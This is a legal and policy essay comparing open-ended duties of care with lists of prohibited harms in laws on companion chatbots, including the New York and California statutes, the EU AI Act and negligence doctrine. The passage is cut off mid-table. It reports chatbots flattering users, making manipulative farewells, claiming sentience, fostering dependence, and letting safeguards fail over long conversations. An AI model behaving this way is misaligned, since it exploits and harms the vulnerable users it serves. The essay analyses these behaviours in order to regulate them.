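# Duties of care and lists of prohibited harms as ways to govern emotionally engaging AI

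## Companion chatbots and two ways of writing a legal duty

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system built or used for a continuing social or emotional relationship. Some, such as Replika, Nomi and Character.AI, are dedicated products that offer a friend, a partner or a fictional character to talk to. Others are general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, that many people also confide in. Legislatures moved quickly after several deaths and lawsuits involving such systems. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve US states with laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

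A legislature can write such a law as an open-ended duty or as a harm list. An open-ended duty sets a general standard of conduct (take reasonable care, act in the user's interest, design for the child's best interests) and leaves courts, regulators and those who write guidance to work out what it means in a given case. A harm list names the outputs a chatbot must not produce and the safeguards its operator must have. Lawyers have long argued over this choice in many fields. It is unusually hard for companion chatbots because some of the harm that worries legislators builds up over months of conversation in which no single message looks wrong.

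### What makes a chatbot a companion

Companion chatbots are usually built on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to generate human-like language. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes how developers of dedicated companions retrain such a model, or give it standing instructions, so that it keeps a consistent persona from day to day. The software stores personal details and mentions them later. It generates expressions of affection, and some products send messages unprompted. Many products add an avatar or a voice, and some allow romantic or sexual exchanges.

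Attachment to such a persona does not depend on deception. Fraser and colleagues stress that users can know they are talking to software and still feel attached. Psychologists have long known that language, interactivity and a familiar social role are enough to trigger social responses to a machine. Not all users are lonely, and many begin with a practical task and only later come to value the company.

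Other features encourage longer use. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), lists sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy), follow-up questions at the end of each answer, daily streaks and points, round-the-clock availability, and farewells such as "I'll miss you" that make leaving awkward.

General-purpose assistants share many of these features, and people use them in similar ways. JCOTS cites a British survey in which 79 per cent of the 13- to 17-year-olds questioned had used an AI companion, with ChatGPT their preferred choice. It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that about a third of respondents had turned to AI for emotional support within a year, but that only 5 per cent of those had used a product marketed for companionship. JCOTS concludes from this that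 policy should not distinguish companion products from other chatbots, which goes slightly further than its own evidence supports. In a test of 25 consumer chatbots with simulated adolescent health crises, general-purpose assistants responded appropriately more than 80 per cent of the time and companion apps only 22.2 per cent. The product category is therefore somewhat predictive of risk, but a law confined to companion products would miss most use of AI for emotional support.

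State statutes differ in which chatbots they cover. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025) covers a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The definition depends on what the system can do, regardless of how it is advertised. The exclusion for business tools is narrow, applying only to bots "used only for" customer service, technical assistance and similar purposes. New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* has a tighter definition. A system must do three things: retain information from earlier sessions to personalise the exchange, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The statute excludes tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding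 the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* accordingly describes California's definition as slightly broader. Fraser and colleagues read the Californian statute as covering ChatGPT, but find its position in New York unclear.

The European Commission has tried to avoid that doubt. Its proposed KIDS Act of 17 September 2026 expressly covers "general conversational chatbots" (Roeingh 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). JCOTS suggests instead covering every chatbot and then exempting those whose structure makes a relationship unlikely, for example because they keep no memory between conversations or cut off continuous use after three hours.

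### Harm in one message and harm across many

Some harms come from a single chatbot message, such as one that encourages suicide, explains how to hurt somebody, or describes sex to a child. Anyone who reads the message can see the problem, and a filter can in principle block it.

Relational harm is different in kind because it builds up through a pattern of interaction and can't be located in any one message. The relational harms JCOTS lists include obsessive attachment, the replacement of friends by the chatbot, a declining ability to handle conflict with real people, and delusions that grow through constant affirmation. A chatbot that asks a fifteen-year-old about their day every evening for a year may do harm if the teenager has stopped seeing anyone else, even though the question is harmless on its own. Unlike harmful posts on a public platform, these exchanges are private, so no outsider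 sees the pattern form.

The boundary is less clear in practice. In the worst incidents that Fraser and colleagues review, dangerous messages came during long, emotionally intense exchanges, often with a user who had become isolated. Some research that JCOTS cites suggests that long conversations can cause built-in safeguards to fail. When that happens, the relationship helps cause the dangerous output.

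Many users report that these systems help them. They value having a reliable listener without social risk, and the chatbot often supplements human company during illness, loss or stress. JCOTS found studies reporting less loneliness, depression and anxiety, and a survey in which nearly 40 per cent of teenage users of AI companions had used social skills from the chatbot in human relationships. The samples were mostly small and the study periods short. In one study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions, symptoms improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible by three months. Much of the research on dependence has the same weaknesses, and most of it shows only correlation.

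Laws on companion chatbots are hard to draft because the same feature can both help and harm users. Constant availability helps a person through a bad night and also makes it easier never to ring a friend. Removing a feature can hurt too. Users reported a sense of loss when OpenAI toned down ChatGPT's emotional style and when Replika tried to curb overdependence. Unlike a ban on encouraging suicide, a ban on warmth might take away something users should want to keep.

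### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an influential economic analysis of this choice, the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when they receive their content. A rule receives its content before people act, while a standard receives much of its content afterwards, when a court or regulator judges what somebody did. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. A court applying the speed limit only has to find out how fast the car was going, but a court applying the standard must also decide what speed would have been excessive on that road in that weather.

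Rules take more work to write than standards because the legislature has to settle the answer in advance. For example, a rule requiring chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human, or that it is time for a break, has to say how often. The California Legislature requires a reminder at least every three hours for users whom the operator knows to be minors. Two Virginia bills of 2026 would have required reminders that the chatbot is not human every 30 minutes, and JCOTS, which studied those bills, proposes break reminders every two hours. Research should establish which interval, if any, works, and JCOTS itself describes the proposed policy solutions as untested. With a standard such as "take reasonable steps to prevent compulsive use", a legislature can act before that research exists and leave the details for later.

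Once the law is in force, a standard becomes more expensive than a rule. An engineer can comply with a three-hour reminder requirement by setting a timer. Under a duty of reasonable care, each operator must work out separately what a court would consider reasonable, perhaps with the help of lawyers and psychologists. Some will take too few precautions, and others will pay for precautions that no court would have required. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. Even a crude rule may therefore change behaviour more than a standard does.

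The same difference appears in enforcement. Under the reminder rule, a court only has to decide whether the reminder appeared. Under the standard, it must decide what a careful operator would have done and whether this operator did it, probably after hearing experts on both sides. But once a court has held that an operator acted unreasonably in ignoring a certain warning sign, other operators have something close to a rule on that point.

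A simple inequality captures the comparison. Let *D* be the extra cost of drafting a rule, *n* the number of times the conduct occurs, *a* the saving each time somebody has to work out what the law requires, *p* the share of occasions that end up before a court or regulator, and *e* the saving in each such case. The rule is cheaper overall when

*n*(*a* + *pe*) > *D*.

Frequent conduct makes *n* large, which favours a rule if the occasions are similar enough for one answer to fit them all. When conduct is rare or varied, a legislature would spend heavily on provisions that hardly ever apply, so it does better to wait and judge cases as they arise. Negligence law is the familiar example, because accidents are common but the same combination of circumstances seldom recurs.

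Companion chatbots raise some problems that suit a specific rule and others that suit a general duty of care. Users often mention suicide to them. Fraser and colleagues, working from OpenAI's figure of about 0.15 per cent and a user base of around 800 million, estimate more than a million such conversations a week on ChatGPT alone. The minimum response, a referral to a crisis line, is much the same each time, so a legislature can specify it once rather than leave every operator and court to work it out. Dependence is harder to address with a specific rule. A great many people may be at risk of it, but whether a given relationship is harmful depends on the user's age, illness and isolation, the chatbot's persona, and whether the chatbot crowded out other people or helped the user back to them.

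A few large companies serve most users, and each can afford to study what reasonable care involves, so a rule saves less here than a traffic rule that spares millions of motorists the same work. The products also change within months, so a rule may be out of date before its savings cover the cost of writing it.

Rules are often criticized for catching harmless conduct and missing harmful conduct, but this is partly a problem with simple rules rather than with rules in general. The three-hour reminder, for example, may interrupt a teenager during a long evening of homework and never reach one who confides in a chatbot for two hours every night. Kaplow treats a law's complexity as separate from when it gets its content. A legislature could write a more complex rule, such as one that counted hours per week, and still fix everything in advance.

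### Clauses between the two ends

Hardly any statute consists entirely of rules or entirely of standards. The California Legislature's list of duties towards minors contains the three-hour interval, but it also requires operators to take unspecified "reasonable measures" to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. The general duty to disclose that the chatbot is artificial also depends on a standard, because it arises only where "a reasonable person" would be misled. The central safeguard in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) is a protocol to take "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation. The statute requires the protocol to include detection and referral to a crisis service, and leaves the rest open.

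Broad duties turn into specific rules just as often. Britain set out to create a broad duty of care for online platforms but, in the view of Fraser and colleagues, ended up with fairly specific rules that protect a company from liability if it follows them. They attribute this to pressure for certainty about what the duty requires, and they expect chatbot companies to press for the same. "Open-ended duty" and "harm list" therefore describe a law's main emphasis. For any single clause, it is more useful to ask who decides what it requires, and whether they decide before or after the operator has acted.

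### Three kinds of measure

Laws differ in what they act on as well as in when they get their content. Fraser and colleagues classify measures by what they act on, drawing on the 2025 statutes of California and New York, an Australian industry code that the country's eSafety Commissioner enforces, and OpenAI's own policies. They call limits on access and content "locks and blocks". A lock keeps some users out, usually by age, and a block stops certain outputs. Relational measures act on the relationship between user and chatbot. Accountability measures make the operator answer to somebody through reports, complaints procedures or lawsuits.

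| Kind of measure | California and New York | Australian code | OpenAI's own policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and content | No age checks; protocols on suicide and self-harm | Depending on risk, age checks or blocks on self-harm, violent and sexual material | Age prediction; blocks on harmful content |
| Relationship | Reminders that the chatbot is not human | Few explicit measures | Parental controls; transfer of distressed users to less emotive models |
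| Accountability | In California, a right for injured users to sue and annual reports on crisis referrals from July 2027 | Complaints system, annual compliance reports, dedicated safety staff | Little outside scrutiny |

The relational measures in the two American statutes are the weakest of those described here. A reminder that the chatbot is not human is easy to provide and may help some people, but most users already know this. OpenAI's policies go further by treating emotional reliance on the chatbot as a warning sign in its own right, but no regulator can hold the company to them. Fraser and colleagues want all three kinds of measure, along with a general duty of care.

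Legislators have since begun to regulate the relationship itself, using both lists and standards. New York used a list. Senator Gonzalez's bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), began in January as a prohibition on chatbot features "considered unsafe for minors". According to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), the governor signed an amended version on 28 October. It restricts twelve categories of feature for users under 18, including simulated emotion, flattery and the use of things a child confided earlier. The KIDS Act proposal covers similar ground with a standard, requiring providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh asks how a provider can test for a harm that may only emerge over time. Australia's code offered little on this point, but the government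 now proposes to ban chatbots that seek to create "emotional intimacy", according to TechRadar's *Australian government proposes a ban on AI chatbots*.

A duty of care depends heavily on accountability measures. A court or regulator can judge an operator's care afterwards only if someone has kept a record of what happened, and conversations with companion chatbots take place in private, on the operator's own systems.

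## Statutes that list required safeguards and prohibited outputs

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed two months later. Both are mostly lists of prohibited harms. Fraser and colleagues say California's law closely follows New York's, but the wording differs enough that California's law can cover a chatbot that New York's does not. The two states also enforce their laws in opposite ways.

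### Which chatbots the first two laws cover

New York's law applies only to a system "designed to simulate" a sustained human-like relationship. The New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) joins its three tests (memory of earlier sessions, unprompted emotional questions and continuing personal dialogue) with "and", so a product that fails one is outside the law. A company could avoid the law's notice and suicide-protocol requirements by training its chatbot never to ask how users feel unless they bring it up, even if the chatbot still remembered earlier sessions and talked with users every night.

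ChatGPT remembers earlier sessions and will discuss personal matters for as long as the user likes. It asks emotional questions that go "beyond a direct response" in some conversations but not others, and OpenAI could deny that it designed the product to simulate a relationship. Even if OpenAI lost on both points, it could claim the exclusion for systems "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical assistance. That exclusion depends on how the company designs and markets the product, so proof that millions of people confide in ChatGPT would not settle whether it applies.

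In California, the same proof would probably be decisive. The definition in SB 243 depends on what a chatbot can do, and a product that many people use for company is not "used only for" productivity. Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm, therefore warned clients that the law may affect chatbots not designed for purely social use. The definition is broad enough that a shop's help-desk bot that can hold a conversation about a customer's divorce may lose its exclusion because a few customers misuse it. The statute doesn't specify whose use counts.

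### What they require

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires operators, at the start of an interaction, to tell all users that they are not communicating with a human. This notice is required no more than once a day, but operators must repeat it at least every three hours while an interaction continues. California requires a notice to adults only if they would otherwise be misled. It requires the three-hourly reminder only for users the operator knows are minors, so an operator that never learns its users' ages doesn't have to give the reminder.

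New York and California both forbid operators to run a companion chatbot without a suicide protocol. New York's protocol, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* sets out, concerns what the user expresses. California's also concerns what the chatbot produces, since it must aim to prevent suicide and self-harm content from reaching the user. A chatbot that displayed a hotline number and then discussed suicide methods would plainly breach a California-style protocol. In New York, the attorney general would have to argue that the operator had not made "reasonable efforts" to address the danger.

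New York's 2025 law does not address sexual content. SB 243 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from showing a known minor sexually explicit images or "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexual conduct. Written erotic role-play with a fourteen-year-old seems to fall outside both provisions as long as the chatbot never directly invites the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

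New York requires no reports. From July 2027, California will require operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they have. According to the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, that version would have required yearly counts of how often users expressed suicidal ideation and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself, as well as regular outside audits. Those counts would have let the public compare referrals with need. A referral count alone rises both when a system works well and when more users are in distress, and it omits cases the system missed.

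### Who can enforce them

New York's law does not expressly give individuals a right to sue, though commentators disagree about whether they have one. Only one of the five sections in the New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) deals with enforcement. That section, the New York State Senate's *§ 1703. Enforcement* (2025), authorizes the attorney general to seek an injunction against an operator that has broken the law or is about to, and civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The penalties go to a suicide prevention fund. New York courts occasionally infer a private right of action that a statute doesn't state, but they are reluctant to do so when the legislature has already chosen an enforcer. A bereaved family would do better to sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law.

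By contrast, SB 243's only enforcement clause is a private right of action, under which an injured person may claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, along with legal fees and an injunction. The claimant must show an injury "as a result of" the violation. This will be hard when the violation is a missing reminder, because the claimant would have to prove that a pop-up at the third hour would have changed what happened.

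### The laws of 2026

By the end of July 2026, legislators in more than 30 states had introduced almost 100 chatbot bills and 16 states had passed one, according to JCOTS. Tobey and colleagues counted twelve in September, presumably because they included only laws on companion chatbots. Ten of the laws JCOTS counted contain specific provisions for minors. JCOTS traces part of the focus on minors to a White House executive order of December 2025, which discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but exempted "child safety protections". Politics explains this focus better than the evidence does, since JCOTS found documented emotional and relational harm among adults as well as minors.

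New York's second statute (the October act) and California's SB 1119 are the most detailed of the new laws. Both name features that build dependence and forbid them for users under 18.

| | New York 2025 | California SB 243 | New York 2026 | California SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | November 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Main duties July 2027 |
| **Protects** | All users | All users; extra duties to known minors | Minors, and users of unchecked age | Minors, and all users if the operator does not determine age |
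| **Main demands** | Notices, suicide protocol | Notices, suicide protocol, some limits on sexual content, yearly report | No "unsafe" features in twelve categories | Limits on time and memory, fourteen restricted behaviours, risk assessment, audits |
| **Sums at stake** | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Up to $25,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional; actual damages in private suits |
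| **Who may sue** | Attorney general | Injured person | Attorney general | Public prosecutors; harmed children or their parents |

#### New York's twelve features

The New York State Senate's 2026 act drops the earlier definition. It covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which plainly includes ChatGPT. A tool for research or technical assistance is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics. The 2025 law remains in place, so from January New York's rules will cover ChatGPT when the user is seventeen, but it is still unclear whether they cover it when the user is nineteen.

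The new act also affects adults, because an operator must treat every user as a child until it has checked their age. It may provide a restricted feature only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a known minor. It can accept a user's own word only when the user claims to be under 18. Adults who want a chatbot that remembers their troubles will therefore have to prove their age, though operators must offer at least one method that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

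Some of the twelve categories repeat familiar bans on promoting self-harm, disordered eating and drug abuse, or on sexually explicit output. Others restrict how a chatbot relates to a child. It may not imply that they have a personal relationship, make emotional appeals, flatter the child, ask unprompted questions about feelings, or encourage secrecy or isolation. It also may not use personal or health information that the child gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

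The memory ban shows how a precise rule can go wrong. It denies the chatbot the information it would use to build a false intimacy, and an auditor can test compliance in an afternoon. But it has no exception for safety. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been thinking about suicide and asks on Tuesday how many painkillers are dangerous, the operator may not use Monday's conversation to interpret Tuesday's question. California avoids this problem by excluding information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its definition of persistent memory.

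Other items are too broad. A chatbot may not suggest that it is a "real or fictional" character who is human or alive, so a history class could apparently no longer interview a simulated Abraham Lincoln. The act bans "personal opinions" even when the child asks for them. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that several categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general may clarify them by regulation. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to prepare, because the act takes effect nine weeks after it was signed.

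#### California's second attempt

Before California enacted its new law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, which the legislature had passed in 2025. The bill would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. That condition was nearly impossible to meet, because almost any large language model is foreseeably capable of a bad answer. In his veto message, reproduced in a later analysis by the California Legislature, Newsom called the interactions at issue "abhorrent" but objected that the bill might "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether".

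SB 1119, which he signed on 10 September 2026, requires less certainty. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, lists fourteen behaviours that operators must take "reasonable measures to prevent" with child users. They include expressing romantic interest, claiming to be sentient, claiming a special understanding of the child, discouraging breaks, presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going, and "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support".

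JCOTS explains that language models produce their answers probabilistically, so even developers can't know in advance how a chatbot will reply. California's standard is "reasonable measures", so an operator that has trained and tested its system properly does not breach it if one gushing compliment gets through. New York's act does not include that qualification. An operator there could argue that one stray reply is not a "design feature", but the definition includes features that generate a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction.

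SB 1119 also limits how children use companion chatbots. By default, a child may spend no more than one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day with one operator's chatbots. Push notifications and memory between conversations are also off by default, with some latitude from the age of 16. Only a parent can change these settings. A legislature has written relational harm into a harm list by regulating things an engineer can count, so no one has to decide whether a particular friendship with a chatbot is unhealthy. This also makes the limits blunt, and a child who reaches the limit on one company's product can open another's.

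Under the statute, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, provided this would not put the child in serious danger, or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. Once the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable. Press reports have made the requirement to alert parents sound stricter than it is. Lecher, for example, writes that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

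Alongside the list, the statute imposes something close to a duty of care. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the foreseeable risks to children, including severe psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child", and take measures that reasonably mitigate them. This duty can cover features that no legislator thought of, but only public prosecutors can enforce it. Children and parents may sue over the crisis protocol, the default settings and the fourteen behaviours, but not over a poor risk assessment.

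Their claims are also narrower than those under SB 243. The new law drops the $1,000 minimum and requires a child who alleges emotional harm to prove serious emotional distress. It also repeals SB 243's special duties towards minors. The repeal has no delayed starting date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, as Californian statutes normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement duties begin on 1 July 2027. Unless the legislature intervenes, no Californian statute on companion chatbots will require the three-hourly reminder to minors or the measures against sexually explicit images during those six months. The suicide protocol and the notice to users who would otherwise be misled stay in force throughout.

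The first independent audits are due later still, by the start of 2029. Operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most makers of dedicated companion apps, which did much worse than general-purpose assistants in the test with simulated health crises.

### Therapy laws, the GUARD Act, China and the EU

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for some supporting tasks, but may not leave therapeutic decisions or therapeutic conversation to it. The state's professional regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The ban is clear when a company calls its product therapy, but much less clear for a companion chatbot that someone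 talks to every night about their panic attacks and that is never described as therapy. Such use is common. In a survey of psychologists that JCOTS cites, 35 per cent reported patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional. SB 1119 instead regulates conduct, by requiring measures against any attempt by the product to diagnose or treat a child unless it is a regulated medical device.

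The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go further than any of the state laws. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age and remind users every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human. It would also criminalize knowingly or recklessly offering chatbots that solicit minors for sex or encourage suicide, with fines of up to $100,000. A total ban avoids the difficulty of defining flattery, but it would also take away the benefits that some teenagers report. In late October 2026, Levy wrote that Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

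China's Cyberspace Administration published draft measures on human-like interactive AI in December 2025 that addressed dependence more openly than the first American laws. Providers would be barred from designing their services to replace social contact or create dependence, and would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user clearly threatened suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation. Minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. The draft combined a general standard against designing for dependence with a list of specific requirements. It also gave the state a view into very private conversations, which American drafters have mostly tried to avoid. SB 243, for example, keeps personal information out of operators' reports.

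The European Union's AI Act contains a short list of prohibited practices in Article 5, in force since February 2025. The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. A regulator has to show several things in turn:

1. The system used such a technique.
2. The technique had the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
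3. The person took, as a result, a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

A second prohibition covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

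A chatbot that talks a lonely pensioner into emptying a savings account fits Article 5 quite well, but emotional dependence fits it badly, because a person who slowly stops seeing friends may never take a single decision that a regulator can point to. Although the rule appears on a list of prohibitions, nearly every word in it needs interpretation, so a provider can't use a script to check its compliance. Fraser and colleagues note that until recently regulators treated companion chatbots as low-risk under the Act, subject only to its transparency duties. The KIDS Act proposal described earlier would add a rule aimed at emotional dependence itself.

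### Whether telling users about the machine helps

Almost every law in this group relies on a notice telling users that they are talking to an AI. A notice works by correcting a false belief, but most users of companion chatbots already know they are talking to an AI and can become attached anyway. After they read the notice, the next affectionate message sets off the same social response.

Fraser and colleagues also mention a theory more favorable to notices, which holds that human-like cues can prompt people to reflect on what kind of thing they are dealing with. A reminder might encourage such reflection, particularly in somebody who has lost track of time. This is plausible for the message that appears every three hours and suggests a break, though the benefit may then come from the interruption rather than the information.

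Users hold other false beliefs about chatbots. JCOTS cites a 2026 survey by Andrew McStay and Vian Bakir in which most British teenagers said that AI companions understand. A teenager can accept that a chatbot isn't human and still believe that it understands and cares, and somebody in a delusional spiral may be convinced that it is a conscious machine. The notice "You are not talking to a human" contradicts neither belief. The 2026 laws address these beliefs better because they stop the chatbot from claiming feelings, sentience or a special bond with the child. JCOTS would extend the idea to adults through a default model that avoids emulated empathy and personal pronouns, and would replace intermittent notices with a label that stays on the screen.

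A reminder could also hurt someone if it appears while they are describing the worst day of their life, because it may feel like a rejection. Operators could cheaply run a randomised trial, giving reminders to some users and none to others, to measure how often this happens and whether notices reduce dependence at all. Until they do, the reasons for notices are that they cost little and that a minority of users really are confused. This supports California's notice for people who would be misled better than New York's notice for everyone.

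### How well a list works

The crisis protocol shows the strengths of a list most clearly. The operator knows what to build, and a regulator can test it by opening an account as a fifteen-year-old, typing a sentence about wanting to die and recording whether the hotline appears. The regulator can also leave a session running to see whether it stops after an hour. Nobody has to read months of private conversation or call a psychiatrist. The state doesn't have to wait for an injury either, since New York's attorney general can act against an operator that is about to break the law.

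A company can comply fully with SB 243 and still offer a product that dominates a teenager's social life, because the statute doesn't mention dependence, isolation, flattery or manipulative farewells. Fraser and colleagues argue more broadly that current laws focus on discrete harms and don't address the power that providers gain from managing people's intimate lives at scale. They therefore favour a general duty of care.

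The 2026 laws address much of this criticism, but in doing so they lose some of the certainty that makes a list attractive. An engineer can implement a one-hour limit from the text, but SB 1119's phrase "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" calls for the same kind of judgement as a duty of reasonable care. A test script can send a thousand messages from a simulated child, but a person or another language model must still decide which replies were disproportionate. New York banned flattery without that qualifier, but operators still can't be sure whether "great question" is now unlawful. The listed items that are easy to check mostly concern time, memory, notifications and crisis referrals. Those that describe the emotional tone of a conversation will need guidance or case law, just as a general duty would.

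Lists also become outdated. Neither of the two new laws names daily streaks or points, for example. New York's attorney general can add any feature that "simulates companionship" by regulation, which is quicker than passing a new statute, but streaks would fit that description poorly because a points system doesn't imitate a companion. California has to rely on the risk assessment to cover what its list omits.

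The remaining danger is that operators will meet the requirements only on paper. A published protocol can still fail in the fortieth hour of conversation. SB 1119 reduces this risk somewhat by requiring auditors to document the tests that show whether an operator's safeguards work, but the full reports remain confidential and the public sees only a summary. JCOTS proposes that operators also report inappropriate responses to crisis situations, from which a regulator would learn much more than from a count of referrals.

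### Free speech

The First Amendment limits what American governments may forbid people to say and what they may compel them to say. Companies and the federal government might both sue on these grounds. The law firm Nelson Mullins reports that the executive order of December 2025 set up a Department of Justice task force to challenge state AI laws, partly under the First Amendment.

Compelled notices are more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to include purely factual and uncontroversial information that is reasonably related to preventing deception. "This is an AI" is clearly factual. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), however, the Court required that a compelled disclosure address a real harm and extend no further than reasonably necessary. A company could argue that a user who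 already knows the truth is not being deceived, so repeating the notice every three hours prevents no deception. Doubts about whether notices work could therefore become a legal problem, more for New York's universal notice than for California's conditional one. States would reply that the notice is short and true and does not restrict what the chatbot can discuss.

Bans on output are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed correlation but not causation. JCOTS concedes that there is currently little evidence that chatbot design generally causes emotional harm. If a court treated a ban on flattery or personal opinions as a restriction on speech, it could well find that the ban also lacked evidence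 of causation.

Defenders of the laws can argue that text generated by a model, which no person wrote or approved, is not anybody's speech, but this is disputed, and users may have their own right to receive it. The Court has long allowed states to keep from minors sexual material that adults may have, so the sexual-content rules have a stronger legal basis than the rest. States can also argue that their laws regulate product design, though this suits some provisions much better than others. New York calls its twelve categories "design features", but nine of them begin with "generate outputs" and describe what the chatbot may not express. California's limits on session length, memory and notifications apply whatever the conversation is about, which should make them easier to defend. All four statutes contain a severability clause, so a court could strike down the ban on flattery and leave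 the crisis protocols in force.

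## The duty of reasonable care in negligence and product liability

A company can comply with a list of prohibited harms and still lose a lawsuit when a user is harmed. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of care but not conclusive proof, so they still apply tort law, the mostly judge-made rules on when one party must compensate another for an injury. Negligence, the broadest tort, depends on how carefully the company behaved, while product liability depends on how safe its product was. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, people who sue chatbot companies typically combine the two, claiming that the product was defectively designed and lacked warnings and that the company neglected reasonable safeguards.

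### The four elements of negligence

Someone who sues a company for negligence must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused them a kind of harm for which courts award damages.

When a product injures a customer, the company's duty of care is seldom in doubt. Nonnecke (2026), in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, treats the duty to use reasonable care in designing products and services as long settled. After a user's suicide, however, a chatbot maker can still argue that it owed no duty. American law rarely obliges anyone to rescue a stranger, and courts have traditionally held others responsible for a suicide only in limited circumstances, such as when a hospital had custody of the patient. The company will argue that the crisis began elsewhere and that it had no duty to intervene, while the family will argue that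 the chatbot made the crisis worse, for example by agreeing with a despairing user night after night, and that a company owes care to people it puts in danger.

The duty extends only to foreseeable harm, meaning the general kind of harm that a reasonable company in the same position would have anticipated, even if this company did not. The claimant doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the particular user or messages involved. After several lawsuits and OpenAI's own count of users who mention suicide, few chatbot makers could now call a user's suicide unforeseeable. Dependence is more arguable because the research is weaker, but it is becoming more foreseeable as studies and complaints accumulate. A design that met the duty in 2022 may therefore breach it in 2026, even without new legislation.

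Breach depends on how much care was reasonable. Causation is often the hardest element to prove because many users who come to harm were already lonely or ill.

Negligence law requires proof of damage, which limits its use against relational harm. Courts readily compensate death and physical injury but are much more cautious about emotional harm on its own, and many look for a diagnosable illness or another sign of severity. A teenager who has drifted away from all their friends during a year of nightly conversations has lost something important, but probably can't sue until the isolation has led to depression or self-harm.

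### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reduced the question of breach to three quantities. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. A company that omits the precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Consider a safeguard that ends a conversation after repeated signs of crisis and puts the user in touch with a crisis line. All the figures here are invented. Suppose that the safeguard costs $40 each time it operates. Engineering and staff account for $10, and the other $30 represents the loss to users who were in no danger and wanted to go on talking. Suppose also that a death counts as a loss of $10 million and that the safeguard prevents ten deaths for every million conversations it ends. *PL* is then $100,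 so a company that left the safeguard out was careless. With a lower *P* the answer changes:

| Deaths prevented per million conversations ended | *P* × *L* | Result when *B* is $40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | No breach |
| 4 | $40 | Break-even |
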